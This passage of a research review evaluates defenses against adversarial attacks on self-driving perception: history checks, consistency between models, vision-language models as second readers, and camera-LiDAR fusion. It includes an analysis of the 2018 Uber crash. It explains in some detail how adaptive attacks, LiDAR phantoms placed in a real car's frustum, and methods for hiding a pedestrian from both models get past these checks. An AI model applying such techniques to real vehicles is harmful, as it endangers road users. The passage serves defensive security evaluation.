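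When the fake objects were dense, with up to 200 points, ADoPT flagged 97.2% of frames containing a fake car, 98.3% with a fake cyclist and 95.2% with a fake pedestrian. It raised false alarms in 4.5% of clean frames. With sparse fake cars of up to 64 points, it flagged 85.4% of attacked frames and wrongly flagged 9.3% of clean ones.

The researchers tuned the clustering separately for each attack. A cluster needed at least 17 points close together for dense phantoms, but only 9 points spread over a wider area for sparse ones. The type of attack isn't known in advance, so a car would have to use one setting or run both and get the false alarms from each.

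ADoPT is also slow. The prototype took 2.1 seconds to produce a result, and a car at 50 km/h covers 29 meters in that time. A coarser version took 0.7 seconds and kept about 87% of the accuracy.

### Comparing a label with the way the object moves

An attacker can also leave a real car in plain view and change only its label, for instance with a pattern that makes a camera-based detector report a person. A check for missing history won't catch this because the car has a real past, but the object still moves like a car, not a person.

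*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) introduces PercepGuard, which checks the detector's label for each tracked object against the history of its bounding boxes. A small recurrent network reads the boxes one at a time, keeping a running summary, and assigns a class using only four numbers per box: horizontal position, vertical position, height and width. If that class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm. Pedestrians tend to have tall, narrow boxes that slide toward the edge of the picture as the car passes, while a car ahead in the same lane has a wider box that stays near the middle.

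On BDD100K, a set of driving videos from the United States, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of normal tracks. It caught nearly every attack by someone unaware of the check. An attacker who knows about the check can design a pattern that changes the label and makes the detector draw a tall, narrow box. With the largest patches, PercepGuard caught 85.7% of these attacks.

The remaining attacks work because boxes show only relative motion. A car you follow at 30 miles an hour stays in the middle of the picture, and so does a pedestrian standing in front of your stopped car. Your own speed distinguishes the two cases, because a pedestrian couldn't stay ahead of a car moving at 30 miles an hour. When Man and colleagues added the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed as inputs, PercepGuard caught 99.4% of adaptive attacks.

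Their abstract gives this 99% together with the 5% false positive rate, but the 99% comes from CARLA, a driving simulator, where the false positive rate was 8%.

The added inputs also give an attacker more to forge. The detection rate fell to 85% when the attacker could falsify the speed sensor as well as the camera, and to 73% when the attacker could also falsify the LiDAR. But forging speed readings is much harder than displaying a pattern, because it requires equipment within a few centimeters of the victim's car.

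In road tests with a screen on the back of a truck or a projector in the following car, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses occurred when the vehicles were moving at about 2 miles an hour, a believable speed for a pedestrian.

### The rates count different things

| Check | Data | Attack | Unit | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D-TC2 | nuScenes | Phantom car in one LiDAR frame | Phantom that fooled the detector | Over 98% | About 20% of frames, in the ADoPT team's tests |
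| ADoPT | nuScenes | Dense phantom in one LiDAR frame | Frame | 95.2% (pedestrians) to 98.3% (cyclists) | 4.5% |
| ADoPT | nuScenes | Sparse phantom car in one LiDAR frame | Frame | 85.4% | 9.3% |
| PercepGuard, boxes only | BDD100K | Adaptive change of label | Track | 85.7% | 5% |
| PercepGuard with speeds | CARLA simulator | Adaptive change of label | Track | 99.4% | 8% |

False positive rates per track and per frame can't be compared directly. If a car tracks 400 objects in an hour at 10 frames a second, a rate of 5% per track produces 20 false alarms, while a rate of 4.5% per frame produces 1,620.

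### Following image features through a change of label

*PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tracks keypoints, which are small distinctive spots in an image, such as corners, that software can find again in the next frame. It uses earlier frames to work out each keypoint's 3D position and predict where it should appear in the current image. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual positions. If the error is small, the physical scene has continued as expected, whatever the detector reports.

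If the detector loses a car but the car's keypoints appear where PhyScout predicted them, the car is almost certainly still there. If the keypoints match but the label changes from "car" to "bird", one of the two labels must be wrong. For a new obstacle, PhyScout tests whether the keypoints inside the box fit the reported distance. A phantom obstacle reported just ahead fails this test if its keypoints belong to a distant curb. The same mismatch, measured over the whole image, can reveal a false estimate of the vehicle's own position.

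In simulation, PhyScout detected the false data in about 75 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, while Apollo took 208 milliseconds to turn the same data into a control command. The researchers inserted the errors directly into Apollo's internal messages, which made the attacks steadier than a real spoofer could usually manage. They chose the alarm thresholds from only five scenarios per attack, each repeated five times.

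Xu and colleagues also found that an attacker would have to shift more than 62% of the keypoints in a test image to cause a false alarm. But to hide a car from PhyScout, an attacker would only need to disturb the keypoints inside that car's box, which are far fewer.

The method depends on good visibility, and PhyScout is not designed for heavy fog or very dim light. Xu, Deng and Zhang, in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, extended the method to other robots and reported a 99.5% success rate in simulations without fog. In fog the rate was zero, as it was for PercepGuard and a third method. They also saw false alarms at highway speeds, where fewer keypoints remain stable from frame to frame.

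### The 2018 Uber crash

Software can lose an object's history without any attack. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the road was dry and had street lighting.

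The software detected Herzberg in good time but did not label her consistently. Smart Cities Dive, summarizing the NTSB's findings, reports that the label changed several times and that the labels included "vehicle" and "other". *Blind Spot*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, explains that each change reset the tracking, so the software did not recognize that she was moving into the car's path.

| Time before impact | What the software did |
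|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected Herzberg |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | Changed her label repeatedly and reset the tracking each time |
| 1.5 seconds | Found her partly in the car's lane, treated her as stationary and planned to swerve around her |
| 1.5 to 1.2 seconds | Relabeled her as a moving bicycle on a collision course and recognized an emergency |
| 0.2 seconds | Alerted the safety driver |

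A history check could have preserved information about her motion. At an ordinary walking pace of 1.4 meters per second, a person moves 5.7 meters in the 4.1 seconds between the first detection and the plan to swerve. Even two positions half a second apart would differ by 0.7 meters, enough to roughly estimate speed and direction regardless of how the software labeled her. After each reset, the software had only one position, which was not enough to estimate her speed.

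An earlier warning would have mattered a great deal. The car was traveling at 40 miles an hour 1.2 seconds before impact, about 21 meters from Herzberg. Braking hard, at 7 meters per second squared, it would have needed about 23 meters to stop. Even if it had braked that hard immediately, it would still have hit her, though slowly. One more second of warning would have given it another 18 meters to stop.

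PhyScout's rule for label changes fits this case well. If an object's label changes but its keypoints continue as predicted, it is still the same object and its history remains valid. A tracker could do much the same by matching detections on position and treating the label as a separate, uncertain property.

Other history checks could have made things worse. 3D-TC2 treats a disagreement about the label as a sign of a phantom, so software that deleted every flagged object might have deleted the detection of Herzberg. PercepGuard needs several frames from the same track, and each reset would have started a new track. The crash supports Man and colleagues' recommendation to pass the alarm to the planner instead of telling it to ignore the object, because a flagged object can be a real person.

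The crash also had causes that better tracking would not have removed. The software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, Uber had disabled the system's emergency steering and braking, and the safety driver was watching a video. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber later told the NTSB its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is the company's own estimate and reflects all its changes together, but it suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information long before the software detected an emergency.

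### Driving models without an object list

PercepGuard and 3D-TC2 need boxes and labels, which an end-to-end driving model may never produce. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) built a detector that needs only the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. A small network condenses each image into 64 numbers. One module then compares the left, center and right views, and another compares the current and previous frames. The detector labels the input as normal, blurred by sound, altered to contain ghost objects, or distorted by electromagnetic interference.

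These attacks can badly disrupt end-to-end models. On a simulated 1,130-meter route, one such model, Transfuser, scored 100 out of 100 without an attack, 36 with blur in about two frames a second, and 0.13 with blur in every frame. Milder attacks gave erratic results. Another model, Interfuser, scored 74 in normal conditions because it drove so cautiously that it ran out of time, but it scored 100 in some runs with interference.

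AD² made no errors on 4,450 test samples from a route not in its training data. It identified every attack correctly and raised no false alarms on 1,780 normal samples. But as with the exposure-rejection defense, a test of this size cannot rule out a rate of about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second.

The perfect score is also weak evidence that AD² would catch unfamiliar attacks, because Sahu and colleagues trained it on the same three kinds of attack they tested it on. In some samples both frames carried the attack, so a sudden change between frames can't explain every detection. The network probably learned what blur and colored stripes look like, as well as how normal views fit together. When the researchers tried a method that looks for departures from normal images, it partly separated the blurred images from normal ones but did not separate images altered by the other two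 kinds of attack.

The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an attack adapted to the detector would need very precise sound or electromagnetic signals. This is plausible, but many earlier detectors of altered images failed once attackers knew how they worked.

### New objects and lasting forgeries

A child who runs out from between two parked cars has no detection history, so 3D-TC2 and ADoPT could flag the child in the first frame for the same reason they would flag a phantom. A false alarm is especially dangerous here because objects that appear suddenly at close range often require the hardest braking. Software that ignored every object without a history would ignore the child until enough frames had accumulated.

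Where a detection first appears can help separate the two cases. Real objects come into view at the edge of the sensor's range or from behind something, while a phantom on an open road appears where the sensor could see clearly a moment earlier. This reasoning fails if the attacker puts the phantom next to a parked truck, because a real pedestrian could also emerge there.

ADoPT accepts a phantom that touches a real object, because its clustering merges the two and the combined cluster contains old points. Cho and colleagues report that most of the attacks ADoPT missed were of this kind, and consider them fairly harmless because a real object is there. That is true of a phantom on the far side of a parked car, but one that makes the car seem to stick out into the lane could still cause the planner to brake or swerve.

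The biggest gap in the evidence is on attacks that last more than one frame. The LiDAR tests of 3D-TC2 and ADoPT inserted a phantom into a single frame after a clean history, and an ordinary tracker would have discarded such a phantom without any extra check. A phantom has to persist to affect the driving, and from its second frame onward the history it is checked against already includes it.

Cho and colleagues suggest deleting flagged points immediately so that the phantom never enters the history. A single miss would defeat this. At a detection rate of 85.4% per frame, the probability of at least one miss in 10 frames is 79% if the frames are independent. Deletion could also repeatedly remove real objects. If ADoPT wrongly flagged a car as it came into view and deleted its points, the car would still have no history in the next frame, and ADoPT would flag it again.

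An attacker could start the phantom far away and bring it closer at a normal speed, giving it a plausible history before it came within range of the shadow check. You et al. note that earlier researchers had already kept a LiDAR spoofer aimed at a moving vehicle, but leave attacks over several frames to future work. The attacker would have to place the points consistently in frame after frame, which is much harder than placing them once.

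Waiting for more frames makes an object's path easier to judge, but the car travels farther before the check finishes. 3D-TC2 and ADoPT compare a new object with stored frames, so they can test it as soon as it appears, apart from computing time. PercepGuard has to collect about five frames of the object first. Man and colleagues put this at 0.17 seconds with a camera running at 30 frames a second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 2.4 meters. But their test videos had only five frames a second, so five frames spanned 0.8 seconds, in which the same car would travel 11 meters. At 30 frames a second, an object moves much less in five frames, so PercepGuard may need more frames to tell a person from a car.

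## Comparing several models that read the same input

History checks have little data on an object that has just appeared. A second model needs only the current image, so it can check a detection in its first frame. If a detector finds nothing in a lane and another model outlines a pedestrian there, at least one of them is wrong. The comparison can also require little extra computation, since many cars already run several models on each camera image to find objects, lane lines and the drivable part of the road.

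These models can all fail at once because they receive the same pixels. Light that washes out a camera image affects every model that reads it. An attacker can also try to alter the image so that all the models agree on a wrong answer.

### Matching boxes with masks

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) compares the output of an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, with that of an instance segmentation model, which marks the exact pixels of each object. The segmentation model also gives each object a box and a label, so software can match its list of objects with the detector's. Two objects match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough, for example if the shared area is more than half of the total area the two boxes cover.

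The check computes the share of the detector's objects that have a match and the share of the segmentation model's objects that have one, then takes the harmonic mean of the two. This simplifies to:

*consistency score = 2 × matches / (objects from the detector + objects from the segmentation model)*

Suppose the detector reports 10 objects, the segmentation model reports 8, and 7 of them match. The score is 14 / 18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the detector report 40 objects, of which only 2 match, the score drops to 4 / 48, or 0.08. The check flags any image whose score is below a threshold.

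Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving images from BDD100K. They attacked one model at a time with projected gradient descent (PGD), which changes an image in many small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error. They limited the total change to each pixel to 16 brightness levels out of 255.

They report the results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Every pair scored above 0.85, most scored above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. The check did worse on smaller changes to the image because the two models disagreed less.

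In a road test, a car approached a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 meters, the segmentation model still found it, and the check logged an attack. The alarm was not connected to the driving software.

### Similar models disagree more under attack

Pairing two models that have as little as possible in common seems safest, and the test results partly support this. The table shows how several models performed on images altered to fool one detector, a Faster R-CNN. A network's backbone extracts features from the image, which other layers then turn into boxes or masks.

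| Model | Task | Backbone | Average precision, clean | Average precision, attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (the target) | Detection | ResNet-50 | 30.2 | 0.18 | Under 1% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 8% |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 8% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 25% |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin | 21.0 | 9.4 | 45% |
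| Faster R-CNN | Detection | Swin | 31.8 | 17.0 | 53% |

Changing the task did almost nothing to stop the attack, while changing the backbone preserved up to half of the accuracy. But pairs with similar backbones were the best at detecting attacks, because the attack caused different errors in each model. For instance, the Faster R-CNN reported far more nonexistent riders and motorcycles than the Mask R-CNN did. With an unrelated backbone, the second model's output stayed closer to the correct one, so the two outputs differed less.

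A designer must therefore choose between detection and correction. A similar pair of models gives a clearer alarm, but then neither output is usable. A dissimilar pair gives a weaker alarm and leaves the car with one partly usable list of objects, although the score alone can't identify which list.

### The adaptive attack and its weight β

An attacker who knows about this check has to make both models wrong and also make them agree. Chen and colleagues first attacked both models at once without asking for agreement. Both became almost useless, but they made different mistakes, and the average consistency score was 0.34, compared with 0.91 for clean images. The team then built an adaptive attack with this objective:

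*β × agreement between the models + (1 − β) × (detector's error + segmentation model's error)*

The weight β sets the attack's balance between making the models wrong (its only goal at β = 0) and making them agree (its only goal at β = 1). The two terms are on different scales, so a high β doesn't mean that the attack optimizes almost entirely for agreement. As β rose, the models agreed more and the check's AUC fell, but the AUC was still 0.95 at β = 0.995. Chen and colleagues conclude that the check is effective against adaptive attacks.

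The test does not fully support that conclusion. The agreement term compares the two models' raw proposals, before the software removes duplicates, while the check scores the final boxes. An attack can therefore improve on its objective without getting closer to passing the check. Chen and colleagues themselves note that the high AUC leaves room for a better objective.

The attacks were also designed to disrupt the whole scene, which is the easiest kind of attack for this check to detect. Someone who wants to cause a crash may only need to hide one pedestrian. Suppose both models correctly report the same 10 objects. If an attack removes one object from the detector's list, the score is 18 / 19, or about 0.95, which is higher than the average for clean images. If it removes the same object from both lists, the score stays at 1. Testing each object separately would catch the first attack but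 not the second.

Every attack except the printed sign was a form of PGD. The team tried neither attacks that query the finished check and adjust the image based on its score, nor a printed pattern aimed at both models. The accuracy figures for the adaptive attack are also for a pair of models with different backbones, not one of the similar pairs the paper recommends.

### What a high AUC can hide

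A car has to run its detector at one threshold with few false alarms, and a high AUC doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch attacks at that threshold. In the worst case, a detector with an AUC of 0.95 could catch no attacks at a 1% false positive rate, because 5% of clean images look more suspicious than every attacked image.

A milder version of this occurred in a 2021 test of a lane verifier. In *Model-Agnostic Defense for Lane Detection against Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Ju and Wagner cut out and straighten the strip of image along each lane line that a detector reports, then use a small three-layer network to check whether the strip shows a real lane line. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of real lines, the verifier caught 96% of fake lines created by subtle changes across the whole image, and 90% under an adaptive attack. It caught about 98% or more of the fake lines created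 by patches, even when the attacker adapted.

The drop from 96% to 90% looks small, but it grows quickly at stricter thresholds:

| Real lines wrongly flagged | Fake lines missed, attacker unaware of the verifier | Fake lines missed, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 3.6% | 8.2% |
| 2% | 7.5% | 21.0% |
| 1% | 16.0% | 49.6% |

The AUC falls only slightly, from 0.984 to 0.971. But to keep false alarms manageable, a car would need a threshold at least as strict as the one in the bottom row, where the adaptive attacker succeeds half the time.

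The adaptive attack was also weak. The straightening step prevents an attacker from optimizing against the detector and the verifier together, so Xu and colleagues attacked them in turn. Repeating this cycle up to four times made the attack less successful, probably because the two stages interfered with each other. Xu and colleagues left a combined attack to future work.

### Ten detectors that failed in 2017

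David Wagner, who worked on the lane verifier, had earlier helped show that a first adaptive test can be misleading. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods from seven papers for detecting adversarial images. Three used a second neural network, and the others used statistical tests, blurring or randomness. An attacker with full knowledge could get past all ten. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, the altered images looked the same as the originals.

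One of these detectors closely resembles a comparison between models. It runs the same network 30 times, randomly switching off some units each time, and flags the image if the answers vary too much. It caught 95% of strong attacks on CIFAR-10 when the attacker did not know about it. The detector would have looked fairly robust from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack alone, since it still caught 60%. They then worked out that their objective was hard to optimize, replaced it with one that pushed many randomized copies of the network toward the same wrong answer, and succeeded 98% of the time.

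The randomness made attacks harder, requiring changes about five times as large on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they had not completely broken. The detectors that relied on a second network did worst, since an altered image that can fool one network can usually fool both. One of them caught 99% of simple attacks, but only 81% of stronger ones, with 28% false positives. It caught none once the attacker took it into account.

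### Thirteen defenses that had passed adaptive tests

By 2020 most researchers were testing their defenses against adaptive attacks, but the tests were often too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, took thirteen defenses from leading machine learning conferences, nearly all of which had come with such a test, and got around every one. Several of them relied on some form of agreement:

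| What the defense compares or combines | Original result | Result under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to differ in their less likely answers | 48% accuracy under attack | 0% |
| Networks that each learn a different yes-or-no question about the class | 57% accuracy under attack | Under 5% |
| One network's answers with and without added noise | 71% of attacks detected | 0% |

In the first row, the original test used only 10 steps of PGD. Taking larger steps reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and using 250 steps reduced it to 10%. Making three attempts per image reduced it to 7%, and a different attack method fooled the ensemble on the remaining images. The ensemble was the same throughout, so the original 48% was mostly a result of stopping the attack too early.

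The noise test failed because it assumed that altered images are unusually sensitive to noise, which was true only of the images that standard attacks produced. Tramèr and colleagues instead made the network's internal scores for an altered image match those of an ordinary photograph of another class, so the test had nothing unusual to detect. A similar defense for speech recognition compared the transcript of part of a recording with the transcript of the whole, and caught none of the new attacks either.

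Some defenses remained partly effective. A set of detectors trained on adversarial examples fell from 55% to 37% accuracy under attack in one version and from 30% to 11% in another. But the general pattern has continued, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defense combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness for deployed systems that handle images and text.

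### An attack that also corrects the context

Other checks compare an object with the rest of the scene. If a detector reports a speed limit sign in the middle of an intersection, where a stop sign would be normal, the context suggests an error. A 2020 check called SCEME does this with numerical profiles that describe how each object relates to its surroundings. For each class of object, a small network learns to reconstruct normal profiles, and a poor reconstruction raises an alarm. SCEME detected a range of attacks with an AUC above 0.95.

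A year later, some of the same researchers defeated the check in *ADC* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) by searching for image changes that would both mislead the detector and keep the profiles normal. They set the check to flag 10% of clean images, which is far too many for a car. On PASCAL VOC, a standard set of labeled photographs, ordinary attacks that changed an object's label fooled the detector 97% of the time, but only 20% of those that fooled it also passed the check. Their adaptive attack fooled the detector 89% of the time, and 91% of those that fooled it passed. The share of attacks that did both rose from 19% to 80%.

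The attack worked partly by making the detector report surroundings that fit the false object. In one image, the detector labeled a car as a television and the parking lot as a table. In another, it labeled a car as a bicycle and reported a nonexistent person on top of it. Scenes with more objects were harder to attack, probably because more relationships had to stay plausible. Busy streets may therefore be harder to attack than the test photographs, most of which contained only a few objects.

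Attackers didn't need access to the defender's models. Yin and colleagues trained their own copy of the system on different images and designed attacks against the copy, which then worked on the original with an overall success rate of 81%. Success fell to 59% when they altered only the target object. This restriction matters on the road, where an attacker can put a sticker on a sign but can't alter every pixel of the scene.

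*PhySense*, a 2025 system by Yu, Li and colleagues, uses a wider range of evidence, including objects' physical attributes, their movements and their relationships over time. It also tries to correct a wrong label instead of only flagging it. The team reports that PhySense resists adaptive attacks. The PercepGuard paper made the same claim about its check of labels against movement. ADC is a reason to want researchers outside the team to test PhySense against such attacks.

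### Why models make the same mistakes

Two models can agree on a wrong answer even when no one is attacking them. If the training images contain few overturned trucks, every model trained on them will tend to miss overturned trucks. Every model also learns to leave out distant cyclists if the people who labeled the images left them out. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) found that similar architectures make similar errors on images, text and tables. When models share features that predict the answer well, the differences between them become negligible.

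Researchers have studied shared errors most thoroughly in language models, where the results suggest that adding a second model from another developer is not enough to prevent them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agree more on wrong answers when they share a developer, architecture or size, but also when they are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more alike as models improve. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), choosing models from different families changed the rate of shared errors by less than one percentage point. These numbers may not carry over to models that detect objects on roads, but the likely cause, similar training data, applies to them too.

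Attacks transfer between models for a related reason. If two models rely on the same visual features, an image that distorts those features will mislead both. Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits and attacked one of them. With enough distortion, 98% of the altered images also fooled the other. This took about two and a half times as much distortion as fooling a single known network, so a second model does make an attack harder to carry out. Tramèr and colleagues note that transferred attacks often fail unless the models are very similar. However, an attacker with copies of both models can optimize against them together instead of relying on transfer.

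### A vision-language model as the second reader

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a written question and answers in text. It learns from a much broader range of images than a driving detector does, so it might make different mistakes. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) gave six VLMs and ordinary driving networks the same attacked images. The attacks used shadows on traffic signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage on vehicles.

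One ordinary classifier, YOLOv5, fell from 95% to 56% accuracy on shadowed signs, and another fell from 96% to 23%. The VLMs fell by only 9 to 16 points, to between 80% and 87%. Among VLMs that were each trained on all three driving tasks together, NVILA did best, classifying 91% of the shadowed signs correctly. In the lane test, the ordinary network's score fell by 40 points and NVILA's by less than one.

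MohajerAnsari and colleagues propose running a VLM alongside the normal perception system but did not measure how well the pair would work. Their figures allow a rough estimate. On shadowed signs, YOLOv5 misread 44% and the VLM NVILA misread 9%. If both models were tested on the same signs, NVILA correctly read about 80% of the signs that YOLOv5 misread, even if all of NVILA's own errors were among them. Comparing the two outputs would have exposed those YOLOv5 errors. The models would also disagree on about 4% to 6% of normal signs, but mostly because YOLOv5 had misread them, so many of those disagreements would be useful.

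So a VLM can help even when it sees the same corrupted image, at least if the attacker designed the corruption for a different model. None of these attacks targeted the VLMs, but researchers are now developing attacks that do. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) describes one meant to work on driving VLMs whose internals the attacker can't see. A VLM also can't recover a pedestrian from a completely dark image, or tell from the pixels alone that a sharp, realistic projection of a road sign isn't a real sign.

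Before training on driving tasks, the six VLMs, small open models from 2023 and 2024, read at most 31% of normal traffic signs. Fixing this required training them on the same data as the ordinary networks, which may make the VLMs' errors more like those of the ordinary networks. One VLM took 851 milliseconds per image on a data-center processor. NVILA took 80, within the 100 milliseconds that driving software typically allows, but the computers in cars are much less powerful.

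A VLM's own outputs can also be used to detect an attack on it. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, measure how strongly an image matches a large set of general descriptions unrelated to the classes the model chooses between. An attack that makes the model label a ship as a truck may also produce an unusual pattern of scores across these descriptions. Their detector measures whether similar descriptions get similar scores, how much the pattern differs from that of clean images, and whether it changes when the image changes slightly. A small network then combines these measurements to classify the image as clean or adversarial.

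The detector did well on familiar attacks and kept much of its performance on unfamiliar ones. But the main attacks in the study were designed only to change the model's choice of class, not to keep the other matches normal. An attacker who knew about the detector would try to change the class while keeping those matches normal, much as ADC did with context profiles. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested attacks of that kind, but only on standard sets of small images, not on road scenes.

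### What a convincing evaluation needs

The most important test is an attack whose objective matches the check's actual rule. For the box-and-mask comparison, that means optimizing the score on the final boxes, with a specific goal such as hiding one pedestrian from both models. The test should run the attack until more steps no longer help, start it from several points for each image, and include at least one method that works differently. Automated attack tools aren't enough, because Tramèr and colleagues completely broke two defenses that a leading tool had only partly broken, and such tools often can't be applied to detectors at all.

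Another simple way to recognize a faulty attack is to let it change the image without limit. Its success rate should then reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the image altogether. If it doesn't, the attack is faulty, and its failure is not evidence that the defense works. The original test of the speech defense showed this sign of a faulty attack.

An evaluation should report the true positive rate at a fixed, low false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend 1% for image classifiers, but at 10 frames a second that would produce 360 false alarms an hour, so a driving check needs a stricter limit and long, unbroken recordings to measure its false positive rate. The evaluation should also report the fraction of all attack attempts that both cause the intended error and pass the check. For errors without an attacker, it should report how often all the models make the same mistake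 on difficult but genuine scenes.

Attacks that can change every pixel are stronger than most real ones. A check that fails against them may still stop stickers and projections, which have to work from many distances and angles. To show that it does, designers need to test it with adaptive attacks that have the same physical limits and target every model in the comparison. The stop sign in the road test was designed to fool only the detector, so the test doesn't show whether one printed pattern could hide the sign from both models.

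Finally, other researchers need the code. Seven of the ten detectors in the 2017 study came without it, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them before attacking them. By 2020, code for all thirteen defenses was either public or supplied on request, which made the flaws much easier to find.

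## Comparing different sensors

Cameras, LiDAR and radar measure different physical signals, so a single cause is less likely to corrupt them all in the same way. For example, low sun can wash out a camera image for every model that uses it, but it barely changes how long a laser pulse takes to return from the car ahead. Comparing sensors can therefore catch errors that comparing models on the same image would miss.

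The benefit of comparing sensors depends on how the software combines their data. Some designs merge it so early that no disagreement is left to inspect. Attackers can also make two sensors both detect an object that doesn't exist, or make the detectors for both sensors miss one that does.

### What fusion does with a disagreement

*All You Need for Object Detection* (2025), a survey of detectors for self-driving cars, sorts fusion methods by whether they combine raw data, intermediate features or final decisions. *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025) gives PointPainting as an example of early fusion. Before detection, PointPainting adds image information to each LiDAR point, such as a score for how much the matching pixel looks like part of a car. One network then uses these points to produce one list of objects.

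Other methods combine the sensors' data slightly later, after separate networks have condensed each sensor's data into features. A shared network then turns the combined features into boxes. In both designs, if the LiDAR points suggest a car but the image shows an empty road, the network resolves the conflict internally, in whatever way it learned during training. The output may or may not include a car, but either way it doesn't show that the sensors disagreed.

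*DepthFusion* (2025) describes late fusion as working on finished bounding boxes. If the LiDAR detector lists a car eight meters ahead and the camera detector lists nothing there, software can log the mismatch, wait to see whether it persists, or slow the vehicle it is driving.

Keeping the detectors separate usually reduces accuracy. A distant pedestrian might return six LiDAR points and cover a blurry patch of the image, too little for either detector alone but perhaps enough for a network that uses both. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) notes that late fusion often performs poorly for this kind of reason, and that most recent research has gone into the other designs. It also notes that late fusion keeps working when only one sensor does. A car with enough computing power could drive on the output of an early-fusion detector and run two separate detectors just to compare their outputs.

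### Where a LiDAR point lands in the image

To match the two lists, software has to work out where each LiDAR measurement would appear in the camera image. It first converts the point's position from the LiDAR's point of view to the camera's, and then applies two formulas:

*column = center column + focal length × distance to the right / distance ahead*

*row = center row + focal length × distance below the camera / distance ahead*

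In this example, the image is 1242 × 375 pixels, the size used in KITTI, with its center at column 621 and row 188, and the camera's focal length is 720 pixels. The camera sits 0.3 meters in front of the LiDAR and 0.1 meters lower, and both face straight ahead. The LiDAR measures a point 20.3 meters ahead, 2 meters to the left and 0.6 meters below itself. Relative to the camera, the point is 20 meters ahead, 2 meters to the left and 0.5 meters below. It therefore appears in the image at column 621 − 720 × 2 / 20 = 549 and row 188 + 720 × 0.5 / 20 = 206.

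The software projects the corners of a LiDAR box into the camera image, draws a rectangle around them and measures how much it overlaps with the camera's box. This requires knowing exactly how the sensors are mounted. If the camera has turned by 1° since the last calibration, every point shifts by about 13 pixels. A pedestrian half a meter wide and 20 meters away is only 18 pixels wide in the image, so most of the overlap would disappear even if both detectors were working correctly. PointPainting needs the same projection to find the right pixel for each LiDAR point, and *MLF-4DRCNet* lists sensitivity to calibration among the weaknesses of early fusion.

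The formulas also lose depth information. A point 40 meters ahead of the camera, 4 meters to the left and 1 meter down lands on the same pixel, because doubling every distance leaves the ratios unchanged. A match in the image therefore confirms an object's direction but not its distance.

### A phantom in line with a real car

Comparing LiDAR with camera data usually exposes a phantom object that the LiDAR shows on an empty road. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) tested such phantoms on four detectors that fuse the two sensors. The attack generally succeeded less than 5% of the time against three of them. It succeeded more often against the fourth, but nearly 40% of that detector's detections were false even without an attack.

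Two of the three resistant detectors process the camera image first. A camera detector draws boxes around objects, and a second network searches only the LiDAR points inside those boxes. The second network never examines a phantom on an empty road, so the design corrects the error without detecting it. The design would also miss a real pedestrian whom the camera detector missed, even if the LiDAR measured them clearly.

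The team then exploited the fact that a single camera image does not measure distance. A box in the image corresponds to a pyramid-shaped region of space, called a frustum, that widens with distance. If forged LiDAR points lie in the frustum of a real car, in front of it or behind it, they project into that car's box in the image. The camera and LiDAR detectors both report a car in that direction, so the boxes match. The attack alters only the LiDAR data, and the image provides no distance to check it against.

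In one example, a real car 25 meters away returned 238 LiDAR points. With 20 forged points added about 7 meters behind it, one of the resistant detectors reported the car at the forged position instead of the real one. A vehicle relying on this detection would start braking too late.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated over 75 million attacks on KITTI recordings against these four detectors and three that use only LiDAR. When the real car was 15 to 40 meters away, they could make each detector report a false car in nearly every case. However, they counted a case as vulnerable if any one of many combinations of point count and position worked, so a single attempt would succeed less often. At 35 meters, the best combination also hid about half of the real cars from all but one detector.

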